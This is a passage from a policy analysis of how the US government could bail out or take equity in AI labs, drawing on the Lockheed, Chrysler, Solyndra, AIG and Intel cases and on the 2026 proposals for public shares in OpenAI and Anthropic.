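The distinction does not fit a policy paper OpenAI had published a month earlier. *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) supported expanding federal loan guarantees so that AI companies could buy American-made chips. It listed "reducing financing costs for AI companies procuring high-cost chips" among the benefits. The AI company would be the borrower, and chips are usually the largest expense in its data centers, so a guarantee on the chips would cover much of a data center's cost even if the building had none. OpenAI may have dropped the idea after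 the November uproar, but it had supported it before Friar spoke.

Limiting loan guarantees to chip plants would still expose taxpayers to some of the risk of a slump in AI demand. A slump that emptied data centers would also reduce sales at a new plant that relied on AI companies as customers. But the plant could also sell to phone and computer makers, so the government would probably recover more from a failed chip plant than from five-year-old AI chips.

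### Lockheed, Chrysler and Solyndra

In 1971 the aircraft maker Lockheed was losing money on military contracts and developing the TriStar airliner when Rolls-Royce, which made the TriStar's engines, went bankrupt. Lockheed's banks would not lend more without a federal guarantee. Congress authorized $250 million in loan guarantees, about $2 billion in 2026 prices, in a bill that passed the Senate by one vote. A board of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the company, and the government had first claim on Lockheed's pledged assets.

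Lockheed borrowed up to $245 million under the guarantee and stopped needing it in 1977. The government paid out nothing and collected about $30 million in fees. The guarantee preserved a military supplier and saved Lockheed's banks from a loss, but the TriStar never made a profit, and Lockheed gave up building airliners in the 1980s. Investigators also found during these years that Lockheed had been bribing foreign officials, which the three senior officials on the board had not stopped.

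Chrysler got harsher terms. In December 1979, Congress offered it up to $1.5 billion in guarantees, more than $6 billion in 2026 prices, but only if workers, banks, suppliers, dealers and state governments provided about $2 billion in concessions and new money. Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion and repaid it in 1983, seven years early. The government also held warrants to buy 14.4 million Chrysler shares at $13 each, and it sold those warrants for $311 million after the share price recovered.

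The requirement for concessions is the most useful part of the Chrysler rescue for designing a lab rescue. Cloud providers and chipmakers have the most to lose if a lab stops paying, much as Chrysler's banks and suppliers did. A government could refuse to guarantee any loans until these companies had cut the lab's bills. That would lower the sum at risk and show whether the companies that know the lab best think it can recover.

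In 2009 the Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a maker of solar panels, to build a factory in California. The money came from the Federal Financing Bank, an arm of the Treasury, so one part of the government was guaranteeing a loan from another. Solyndra's panels avoided using polysilicon, which was expensive when the company designed them, but polysilicon and ordinary panels then became much cheaper. In early 2011 the department agreed that investors who put in $75 million of new money could be repaid before taxpayers. Solyndra went bankrupt that September, and the government lost nearly all of the roughly $528 million it had lent.

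An AI lab could fail in a similar way if a competitor found a much cheaper method of training or running models. Its data centers might then be worth far less than the loans on them. Lenders would probably also ask for the same priority over taxpayers in return for new money, and an agency that had already lent billions would find it hard to refuse.

By late 2014 the Department of Energy had lost about $780 million on its loan programs, including the loan to Solyndra, and had earned about $810 million in interest. It had also lent $465 million to the carmaker Tesla, which repaid the loan early, in 2013, and so canceled the government's warrants under the loan's terms. The government bore the whole loss on Solyndra but received only interest from Tesla, which became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

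A rescue may cost the government money even if it is fully repaid. Webel and colleagues point out that the government has to borrow the money it lends, and that an economist would compare the loan's terms with those a private investor would have demanded. Lockheed's fees were probably too low by that standard, since its banks had refused to lend more at their own risk. Chrysler's warrants compensated the government for more of its risk than Lockheed's fees did.

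All three were also very small compared with a modern lab's spending. Anthropic's computing bill for the 12 months after September 2026 is $70.7 billion, more than ten times what Congress offered Chrysler, even after adjusting for inflation. The AIG rescue is closer in size.

### The Federal Reserve's loan to AIG

AIG had sold a kind of insurance against losses on mortgage investments, and by September 2008 it owed large payments to banks. The government gave its account of what followed in a court filing defending itself, *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Francisco, Readler and colleagues, 2018). On Friday, September 12, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. AIG's estimate rose to $45 billion by Sunday, $75 billion on Monday and $93 billion on Tuesday.

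A group of private banks drafted a $75 billion loan in return for 79.9% of AIG's shares, then decided it was too risky even on those terms. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve offered to lend up to $85 billion for the same stake. Officials wanted the shares because they thought interest alone would not compensate taxpayers for the risk. They also feared that easier terms would lead other troubled companies to turn to the government before trying private lenders, and they did not want AIG's shareholders to gain too much from a rescue that thousands of bankrupt companies never got. AIG's board accepted that evening, with one of its 12 directors voting against.

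The $85 billion loan soon proved too small, and federal aid eventually reached $182.3 billion. The government sold the last of its shares in December 2012. Francisco and colleagues put the net return at $22.7 billion, or 5.7% a year. Private banks had refused to make a smaller loan on similar terms, so 5.7% was probably too low for the risk, although no one else was lending on any terms that week.

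A lab's request for help might grow in the same way, since officials would be relying on the troubled company's own estimate of how much it needed. The loan would also be harder to back with collateral. AIG pledged insurance businesses that were still earning money. A lab's main assets would be its model weights, customers and staff, and much of their value could disappear in the weeks it took to find a buyer.

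Starr International, a large AIG shareholder whose owner had once run AIG, sued the government in 2011 for more than $40 billion over the shares. In 2015 the trial court ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to take the shares, but it awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and left its shareholders with nothing. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, argued that the court had read the Federal Reserve's powers too narrowly, and that a Supreme Court decision a week later might have entitled Starr to the shares' market price.

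The courts never settled either point. An appeals court threw out the finding of illegality in 2017 because the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had chosen not to sue, as Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017) summarizes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018. The outcome suggests that a lab's shareholders would struggle to win damages over the terms of a rescue that their own board had accepted. But it is still unclear whether a central bank could legally take shares today.

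### The limits on emergency lending since 2010

The Federal Reserve made the AIG loan under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which let it lend to any individual or company in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law passed after the crisis, narrowed that power in 2010. Emergency loans must now go through a program with "broad-based eligibility", and a program to help a "single and specific company" avoid bankruptcy does not qualify. The Treasury secretary must approve each program, and insolvent borrowers cannot take part. The ban on single-company programs was still in the U.S. Code in May 2026.

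The Federal Reserve (2015) adopted stricter terms in its detailed rule. At least five borrowers must be eligible, and they must pay a penalty rate, above what the market would charge in normal times. A company counts as insolvent if it has generally failed to pay its undisputed debts over the previous 90 days, and officials can also judge it insolvent from its accounts. The Federal Reserve said the rule would not allow another loan like AIG's. It also ruled out grouping several failing companies into one program, so it could not get around the ban with a lending program for five frontier labs.

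The Federal Reserve could still help AI companies through a program open to many companies. In 2020, during the pandemic, it set up programs to buy the bonds of hundreds of large companies, most of which had investment-grade credit ratings. If a panic shut down the whole corporate bond market, a similar program could lower borrowing costs for Microsoft or Alphabet. A program that accepted packages of data center loans could help the companies that build for the labs. OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies, so it would not have qualified on the 2020 terms.

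### What a lab could get without a new law

The Treasury rescued General Motors and Chrysler in 2008 and 2009 with money from the bank bailout law, but its power to make new commitments under that law ended in 2010. The government's remaining loan programs serve other purposes, and the Energy Department has the largest. The administration proposed $76 billion of the department's loans for energy projects in 2027, according to the Congressional Budget Office. These loans can pay for power plants that serve data centers, but not for a lab's cloud bills. In November 2025, the department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy.

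The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital (OSC) lends to companies that make critical technology for national security. The Congressional Budget Office expects OSC's 2027 loans to have a subsidy cost of about $0.2 billion. At the 10% subsidy rate in the earlier example, that would support about $2 billion in loans to a lab, enough to cover less than two weeks of Anthropic's computing payments.

The Defense Production Act comes closest to allowing a rescue. Title III of the act, which Lehane named in his letter, lets the president guarantee loans for production that national defense needs. The president may not guarantee a loan mainly to prevent a bankruptcy unless he certifies to Congress that the bankruptcy would directly and substantially harm defense production. A president could try to make that case for a lab whose models the military relied on. But Congress normally has to fund the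 guarantee's estimated cost, and it has to renew the act every few years. The Pentagon can also pay an essential supplier more than its contract requires, under a 1958 law that it used to help Lockheed in 1971. But the military is one of a lab's many customers, and higher payments on a few contracts would not cover tens of billions of dollars in computing bills.

A lab that needed $50 billion would therefore almost certainly need an act of Congress. Congress took about three months to approve aid for Lockheed and five for Chrysler, while AIG got its Federal Reserve loan in a day. A lab would have to ask for help while it still had several months of cash, and asking would warn its customers, staff and investors that it might fail.

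## Shares in exchange for aid: the US stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government became one of the largest shareholders in the chipmaker Intel without asking Congress for new money. It agreed to release $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, and it took shares in return. Intel's board approved the deal 11 days after President Trump first met the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan.

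One advantage of shares over a loan for a troubled company is that it never has to repay the money. But its existing shareholders end up owning a smaller fraction of the business. The government also takes more risk than a lender, since shareholders get nothing in a bankruptcy until lenders have been repaid.

### Intel before the deal

Intel was once the world's largest chip manufacturer, but Taiwan's TSMC had overtaken it by 2017, and Intel missed most of the AI boom. From 2021 it tried to build a foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design. Like a lab ordering computing capacity, a foundry must spend heavily before it knows how many customers it will have. Intel lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 on revenue of $53 billion. In July 2025 it said it had no big foundry customer and might stop developing its most advanced manufacturing process if it could not find one, according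 to CRN's *Intel’s US Equity Deal*.

Intel was not about to run out of money when the government took its stake. The Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to buy $2 billion of its shares four days earlier, according to Intel (2025). Tan said "I don't need the grant" in a video that the Commerce Department released, according to Reuters' *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025). The deal is therefore a precedent for taking shares in a weak company, but not for saving one from bankruptcy.

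The grants came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that pays companies to make chips in the United States. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion for plants in four states, to be paid as Intel reached agreed milestones. Intel had received $2.2 billion by mid-2025. It had also won $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies.

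Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" in March 2025, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signaled that he might withhold grants. On August 7 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. They met on August 11, and Trump later said he had told Tan that the United States should have 10% of Intel.

A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, then warned Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Stan's *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026), which draws on court documents described by WIRED. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. The board's minutes record that the directors found the proposed terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later.

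### What each side gave

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to shareholders about the August 22 agreement, describes the exchange. The government would pay the remaining $5.7 billion of the factory grants at once and receive 274.6 million shares at $20.74 each. A third party would hold another 158.7 million shares in escrow, releasing one to the government for every $20 of Secure Enclave money it paid Intel. The total came to 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47.

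The escrow terms favor the government. If the program ends before Intel has received all the money, the government gets half of the shares still in escrow for free, and Intel cancels the rest. For example, if $1 billion went unpaid, 50 million shares would be left in escrow and the government would get 25 million of them.

Intel and the US government both called this a 9.9% stake, which is the new shares as a percentage of those that existed before the deal. The stake is about 9% of the total once the new shares are included.

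Trump said he had "paid zero" for shares worth $11 billion, while Intel and Lutnick called the deal an $8.9 billion investment. Both descriptions are partly right. Intel had a signed contract for the factory grants and had already claimed $850 million it had earned but not received. But most of the money depended on further milestones, and a hostile administration could have delayed it for years.

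At the closing price on August 22, the shares were worth $10.7 billion, $1.9 billion more than all the money Intel was due to receive. At that price, the trade was poor even if Intel had expected to lose all its grants. The directors must have valued something else, such as looser conditions, the government's goodwill or protection from risks Shapiro could not predict. He had told them to consider how the administration's support might help Intel with customers.

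### What the terms were for

The stake is passive, with no board seat and no right to information that other shareholders lack. Lutnick had said beforehand that he wanted a return for taxpayers rather than a role in governing the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (2025).

The government must also vote with Intel's board on nearly everything. The exceptions are proposals that would break the agreement, prevent Intel from carrying it out or damage Intel's relationship with the government. This makes the directors harder to remove. The government would cast about 9% of the votes for them, so investors who wanted to replace them would need about 55% of the remaining votes to get a majority.

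The warrant is meant to stop Intel from selling its factories. For five years the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. At a market price of $55, using the warrant would give the government about $8.5 billion at the other shareholders' expense, so they would have a strong reason to oppose a sale. Below $20 the warrant would be worthless, so it deters a sale least when Intel is in trouble, which is also when selling the foundry would be most tempting.

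In return, the Commerce Department dropped most of the conditions on Intel's grants. A second notice, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for August 27, lists them: project milestones, a requirement to share cash from especially profitable plants, and workforce rules that went beyond ordinary law. Intel still could not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and it still faced limits on expanding in certain foreign countries. The government also gave up its right to reclaim earlier payments, which Intel said was for "permanency of capital", meaning that it could plan on keeping the money.

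This was a large concession by the government. Tan had announced in July that Intel was slowing construction in Ohio. Under the old contract, the Commerce Department could have withheld money if Intel missed a project's final deadline. The new contract increased the government's ownership of Intel but reduced its power to make the company build.

The conversion also weakened the reason for having grants. ITIF's *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) objected the day before the deal that Congress created them to offset the higher cost of building in the United States. Suppose a factory costs $10 billion to build and its future profits are worth $9 billion. A $2 billion grant turns a $1 billion loss into a $1 billion gain, so the company builds. If the government takes $2 billion of shares in return for the money, the existing shareholders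 still lose $1 billion, so the company has no reason to build. Selling shares does not make an unprofitable project worth building, though it does help a company that cannot raise money for a profitable one.

### Doubts about the law

The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees but does not mention buying shares. According to LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, the Commerce Department's theory is that its discretion over paying grants lets it ask for shares as a condition. The article also quotes the lawyer Peter Harrell's view that the government has "colorable legal authority" to take stakes in companies, meaning its legal case is plausible enough to argue in court.

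The main argument against this theory is that Congress has explicitly given a few bodies the power to own shares. *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, written by a former Pentagon official for the Council on Foreign Relations, names the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests mostly abroad, and the Small Business Administration. If every agency that pays grants could demand shares, Congress would not have needed to authorize those two separately. That seems the better reading of the law, although no court has ruled on it.

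In March 2026 an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued the directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department in Delaware over the deal. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) argues that no law allowed it, that Intel gave away stock for money it was already owed, and that the directors gave in to extortion. He also objects that they secured the government's votes for themselves. He wants the court to cancel the shares and the warrant.

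The Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April, and in May the department and Intel each asked the judge to dismiss it, as Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) records. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A hearing is set for December 10, 2026.

The judge could dismiss the case without deciding whether the stake is legal. Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf without its board's agreement, and Starr lost its claim over the AIG shares because it lacked such agreement. Paisner argues that asking Intel's directors would be pointless because they approved the deal and feared the president.

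Intel had warned shareholders that Congress, a court or a later administration could find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable". Its August 22 notice describes several other risks:

- The Commerce Department can change the agreement on its own to comply with future federal law, and Intel might struggle to enforce a contract against the government.
- Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, where a government stake could bring it under foreign subsidy laws.
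- Other companies might be less willing to merge with Intel or buy parts of it.
- Other governments that had promised Intel grants might ask for shares too.

An AI lab would also face the first two risks, since a foreign government might hesitate to run its public services on a model partly owned by the US government.

### What happened to Intel afterwards

The value of the government's shares rose more than fivefold in ten months and then fell 60%. The June and November figures come from *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026), and the July figure comes from *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026).

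| Date | Value of all 433.3 million shares | Approximate price per share |
|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | $10.7 billion | $25 |
| June 22, 2026 (record close) | $61 billion | $141 |
| Late July 2026 | $42 billion | $97 |
| November 6, 2026 | $24 billion | $55 |

The November value is still $15 billion more than the government agreed to pay. But part of the stake was still in escrow in July, and selling so many shares would probably push the price down. The government could not have sold at the June peak because the agreement barred any sale for the first year.

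Some of Intel's recovery may have come from the government's help. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel in September 2025. In June 2026 Trump said that Apple had agreed to buy chips from Intel (Wheatley, 2026, *President Trump claims Apple has agreed to buy chips from Intel*). A president who announces a company's new customer helps it in a way that most shareholders cannot. But Lutnick had been asking technology executives to help Intel before the government owned any shares, so some of this support might have come without the stake. The chief executives of Microsoft, Dell, HP and Amazon's cloud business praised the deal when Intel announced it, but CRN noted that none of them made a new commitment.

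The share price gives a rough idea of how much investors thought the stake was worth. Intel's shares rose nearly 6% on August 22, adding around $6 billion to the company's value. US shares overall rose about 1.5% that day, so not all of the gain came from the deal. But Lutnick had confirmed the talks three days earlier, so the price probably already reflected some of the deal's effect.

Even if the true effect was 10% or 15%, it would be small compared with a rise from $25 to $141. The government had the same stake in June and November, so ownership cannot explain the 60% fall between those dates. Intel's shares lost about a third of their value between late June and late July, when technology shares in general were falling. Demand for AI chips, and investors' changing opinion of it, probably explains most of the rise and the fall. The government made a large paper profit mainly because it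 bought chip shares before a boom.

### The other federal stakes

Intel is the largest of many such investments. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a public tracker from the Council on Foreign Relations, counts 30 deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025, with a third of the money in Intel. The Commerce Department took part in 17 of them, the Defense Department in seven, the DFC in six and the Energy Department in two. The deals include $400 million for the rare-earth producer MP Materials and a golden share in U.S. Steel. The tracker counts announcements, and some, including nine quantum computing deals from one week, may be closer to outlines than to signed contracts. That may be why the Cato Institute's estimate was lower.

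The bank and car rescues of 2008 and 2009 were emergency measures that the government planned to exit quickly. Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake* points out that several agencies made the recent deals separately and outside any crisis. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called the Intel stake "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", or state investment fund. The Pentagon has since set up a unit to arrange deals worth up to $200 billion.

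The government publishes no full list of these holdings. Roytburg explains that federal budget rules treat a share purchase as money spent and provide little means of recording later gains, so no budget document shows how far the Intel stake has risen in value. Congress gave the 2008 bank rescue its own inspector general and an oversight panel, but the current stakes have neither. Roytburg also reports that accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. The president could therefore gain personally from decisions that help Intel. The White House says his children manage his assets in a trust, and nobody has alleged insider trading.

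The government took a stake in Intel but did not ask for shares in TSMC or Micron, because both were increasing their American investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Won't Seek Equity From Chipmakers With US Investment Plans* (2025). Both could also have refused more easily than Intel. A commentator on PBS said that earlier CHIPS Act grants came without equity partly because profitable foreign chipmakers would have turned down grants that required it.

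Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* proposes judging a government stake by whether it has a defensible legal basis, a clear purpose, an advantage over other tools and a planned exit. The Intel stake does poorly on most of these criteria. Its legal basis is doubtful, and the grants it replaced gave the government more say over what Intel built. The agreement restricts how the government may sell but sets no date or target for selling. The purpose is clearer, since the warrant protects American ownership of the factories, but the government could have obtained a similar warrant without taking the shares.

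### What would carry over to an AI lab

The Intel deal was quick because Congress had already provided the money. Labs have no comparable unpaid grants. An administration could still press a lab for shares by threatening its federal contracts or export permissions, but a lab that gave in would receive no cash. To rescue a lab by taking a stake in it, the government would have to find money to pay for the shares.

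A failing frontier lab would also need far more money than Intel did. The $5.7 billion Intel received at closing would cover Anthropic's computing payments for about a month. Buying 9.9% of OpenAI at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion would cost about $124 billion, more than four times the combined value of all 30 deals the Council on Foreign Relations counted. A failing lab would be worth much less, so the same money would buy a larger stake. The Pentagon's $200 billion unit is the only part of the current program on this scale, and its power to buy shares depends on the same disputed reading of the law. In 2026 Congress was considering a change to the Defense Production Act that would let the president take equity stakes, which could remove that obstacle.

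Intel's factories also made the government's position safer. If Intel fails, the buildings and much of the equipment will still be in Arizona and Oregon, and the warrant discourages the company from selling them. A warrant on an AI lab's shares could take effect if the lab sold its model weights or came under foreign control, but no warrant would stop researchers from leaving for a competitor. Like Intel's, the warrant would also lose its deterrent effect if the lab's share price collapsed.

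The passive terms would probably be easy to copy, and a lab's founders and investors would welcome them. But they would give the government no more information about the lab's models than any other shareholder gets. If officials wanted to inspect those models or limit their use, they would have to write those rights into the agreement separately, whereas in Intel's case they gave up conditions they already had.

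## The 2026 proposals for public shares in AI labs

Intel gave up shares under government pressure, but in 2026 OpenAI suggested giving shares away. That year Senator Bernie Sanders also introduced a bill to take half of every large AI company. No frontier lab appears to have transferred shares to the government by early December. These plans were meant to spread the gains from AI, not to rescue labs, but a government that owns part of a lab may find it harder to let that lab fail.

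| Proposal | Who gives the shares | How many | Votes | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, April | AI companies, which would help start the fund | No figure | Left open | Every citizen |
| President Trump's "partnership", June | Labs that agree to it | No figure | Left open | The American public, possibly through dividends |
| Sanders's bill, June | AI companies with over $200 million in annual AI sales | 50% | Half of all votes | Everyone in the country, through payments and public services |
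| OpenAI's reported offer, July | OpenAI, and other labs if they agree | 5% each | Left open | Households |
| Anthropic's own fund, October | Anthropic | 5%, rising with the company's value | None for the government | Causes that Anthropic chooses |

### OpenAI's offer and Trump's response

OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund, with some of its first assets provided by AI companies. The fund would invest in AI firms and other businesses and pay some of the returns to citizens. Sam Altman called the paper a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

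Altman had been making a similar case in private since early 2025, when he first pitched government shareholding to Trump, according to NOTUS reporting cited in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). By June 2026, senior officials and AI executives were discussing voluntary transfers of shares, whose returns would fund public purposes such as dividends for every household.

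Trump endorsed the idea on June 5. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that people would like AI better if they shared in its success. He also said that he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. Supporters in the industry had much smaller stakes in mind, between 1% and 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at the time. Altman and his colleagues had suggested that each American AI company do the same, according to TechNews' *OpenAI 傳撥 5% 股權共享 AI 利潤，Anthropic 與美國政府未討論* (2026). The talks were at a very early stage, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. One option was to put the shares in Trump accounts, the children's investment accounts that Congress created in 2025.

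A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. If Anthropic gave the same share at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking before its listing, the two stakes would total $132.5 billion, or about $390 for each American. A fund that paid out 5% of its value every year would send each person about $19 a year. The payments would matter to household budgets only if the labs became many times more valuable or many more companies joined.

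Trump's latest public position seems to be the one he gave TIME (2026) in an interview published on October 1. He said he would not nationalize the labs. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He also said the Intel stake had made about $60 billion, which was roughly its whole value at the June peak.

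### Anthropic's separate plan

Anthropic supports sharing the gains from AI but has not made an offer like OpenAI's. It has argued for investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. As of July, Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

When Dario Amodei said in September that "the government and the public needs to have a stake" in AI, he was talking about control, not shares. His next sentence, in a clip that the journalist Rupar (2026) posted, was "And that's why we've supported regulation." *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Amodei also said he was uneasy about private companies controlling AI, and that he preferred joint governance to control by the government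 alone.

In October Anthropic announced a fund of its own, committing 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The money might go to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. With earlier pledges, the fund would bring the shares set aside for the public good to about 20% of the company, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

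Anthropic will own this fund outright, so the government gets no shares, votes or income from it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. The public might have less say under this plan than under OpenAI's, but officials would have no investment to protect if Anthropic got into trouble.

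### Sanders's 50% tax

Sanders described his plan in early June and released the Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18. It covers companies that run AI data centers, make the chips and equipment inside them, develop or sell large AI models, or build robots that use AI. A company qualifies once those businesses take in more than $200 million a year. Anthropic now takes in that much in a little over a day, so the tax would reach far beyond the frontier labs.

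Each company would have to issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund owned half of it. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another billion. The government would pay nothing for them, and the existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. A company that handed over too few shares would have to bring the fund's stake up to 60%.

The fund would receive half of every class of shares. Anthropic would therefore have to issue a second share like the one that gives its founders a majority of votes, and the founders could no longer outvote everyone else.

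A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would elect as many company directors as its votes allowed. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment or the company's solvency ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority. It could not pass a measure that every private shareholder voted against, but some shareholders never vote, so it would usually win.

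Sen. Bernie Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Most of that value would come from chipmakers and the AI businesses of large technology companies. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, at the values above, would make up less than a fifth of the $7 trillion.

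The payments would cost about $350 billion a year, and the bill does not make clear where the cash would come from. The bill would not require the fund to sell shares to make the payments. Profitable chipmakers could pay dividends, but a lab that is still losing money would have to borrow or sell new shares to pay one.

The bill would also make some labs more likely to fail. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Google DeepMind might keep the AI data centers it uses, but Alphabet's advertising profits could no longer cover its losses. DeepMind would then depend on outside investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now.

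The commission could not use the fund's money to help an insolvent or failing AI company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money.

Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### Why labs would probably need a new law

The government received its Intel shares in exchange for grants it had awarded but not yet paid. Labs have no such grants, so Congress would probably have to provide the money if the government wanted to buy a stake in one.

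Donated shares would cost the government nothing, but paying a national dividend from them would almost certainly require a new law. An agency might have an existing power to accept and hold the shares, but federal officials must normally pay any money they receive into the Treasury, and only Congress can decide to send it to households. Trump accounts would not be an easy way around this, because the 2025 law limits them to broad index funds. Such a fund could hold a lab's shares only as a small part of its holdings, and only once the lab was on the stock market.

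Sanders's bill would supply that law if it passed, but owners would probably challenge it in court. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains that the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, including shares. Sanders calls the transfer an excise tax on AI activity. Courts rarely treat a tax as a taking, but few taxes have given the government half the votes in a company, as this one would.

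### What happens to the public's shares in a crisis

Suppose the government accepts 5% of a lab worth $1.25 trillion. If AI then disappoints investors and the lab's value falls to $100 billion, the government's shares drop in value from $62.5 billion to $5 billion.

The lab now needs $100 billion to pay its computing bills, and private investors provide it in return for new shares. The cash raises the company's value from $100 billion to $200 billion, so the new investors own half of it and the government's stake falls from 5% to 2.5%. Dilution is this drop in an owner's percentage of a company when it issues shares to someone else.

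The government's shares are still worth $5 billion, because 2.5% of $200 billion equals 5% of $100 billion. Dilution at a fair price reduces an owner's share of votes and future profits but not the value of its shares on the day of the sale. The $57.5 billion loss came earlier, when the price fell. To keep its 5%, the government would have to invest $5 billion of the new money.

But a lab close to bankruptcy might not get a fair price. If the new investors insisted on paying half price, they would own two-thirds of the company, and the government would be left with 1.7%, worth $3.3 billion. Officials could avoid that loss by buying shares on the same terms, and they could describe the purchase as protecting the public's investment.

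Sanders's bill would prevent any dilution of the fund's stake. Whenever a company sold shares to investors or paid its staff in shares, it would owe the fund an equal number. This would protect the public but make a private rescue much harder.

If a lab worth $100 billion is half owned by the fund and raises $50 billion, it will be worth $150 billion and the new investors will own a third of it. Because the rule keeps the fund's share at half, the old private owners are left with a sixth. Their shares fall from $50 billion to $25 billion, and the fund gains the $25 billion they lose. Without the rule, their shares would still be worth $50 billion.

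If the lab needed $100 billion, the new investors would require half of a $200 billion company. The fund would own the other half, and the old private owners would have nothing. The old owners might still agree if the alternative was bankruptcy, but they would first try to borrow, sell the company's assets or ask the federal government for help.

### How a stake in a healthy lab could lead to a bailout

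If a healthy lab gave the government 5% of its shares, the gift could make a later bailout more likely by leading lenders to expect one and giving officials more to lose if the lab failed. The gift itself would not be a bailout, since the lab would receive no money, and owning shares does not oblige the government to pay a company's debts.

In the earlier loan guarantee example, the expected loss on $100 billion of lending was $15 billion. Suppose the government holds shares in the lab but doesn't guarantee its loans, and lenders see an even chance that the government would repay them in full after a default. Their expected loss would fall to $7.5 billion. The stake would then create moral hazard much as a backstop does, even though no official had promised to repay them.

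A sensible investor ignores money that is already lost, so the government in the example would have been foolish to spend $60 billion just to save shares worth $5 billion. But politicians also want to avoid blame. Trump has boasted about the profit on Intel and said he "should be a stockbroker", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. A president who had taken credit for a $62.5 billion gain would not want to explain why it had disappeared, and voters who owned shares through their children's accounts might see the loss themselves.

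The pressure would be greater with Sanders's fund. If AI shares fell by 80%, about as far as the Nasdaq fell after 2000, the annual payment would drop from about $1,000 a person to about $200. Families and public services that had come to depend on the money would ask Congress to protect it. Sanders's office argues that AI companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value, which is true in the sense that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares.

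Still, the government can rescue a company without owning any of it beforehand, as it did with AIG. If a very large lab failed, the damage to lenders and suppliers would probably influence officials more than a 5% stake would. The stake could be the deciding factor for a smaller lab whose collapse the economy could absorb.

If the government owned shares in every lab, it would have less reason to save any one of them. If OpenAI closed and half its value moved to competitors in which the government held the same fraction, the government would lose half as much as it would if it owned shares only in OpenAI. But an industry-wide slump would reduce the value of all its holdings and give it a reason to support the whole industry. The fund OpenAI originally proposed would be less exposed to such a slump because it would also own businesses outside AI.

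### Objections and replies

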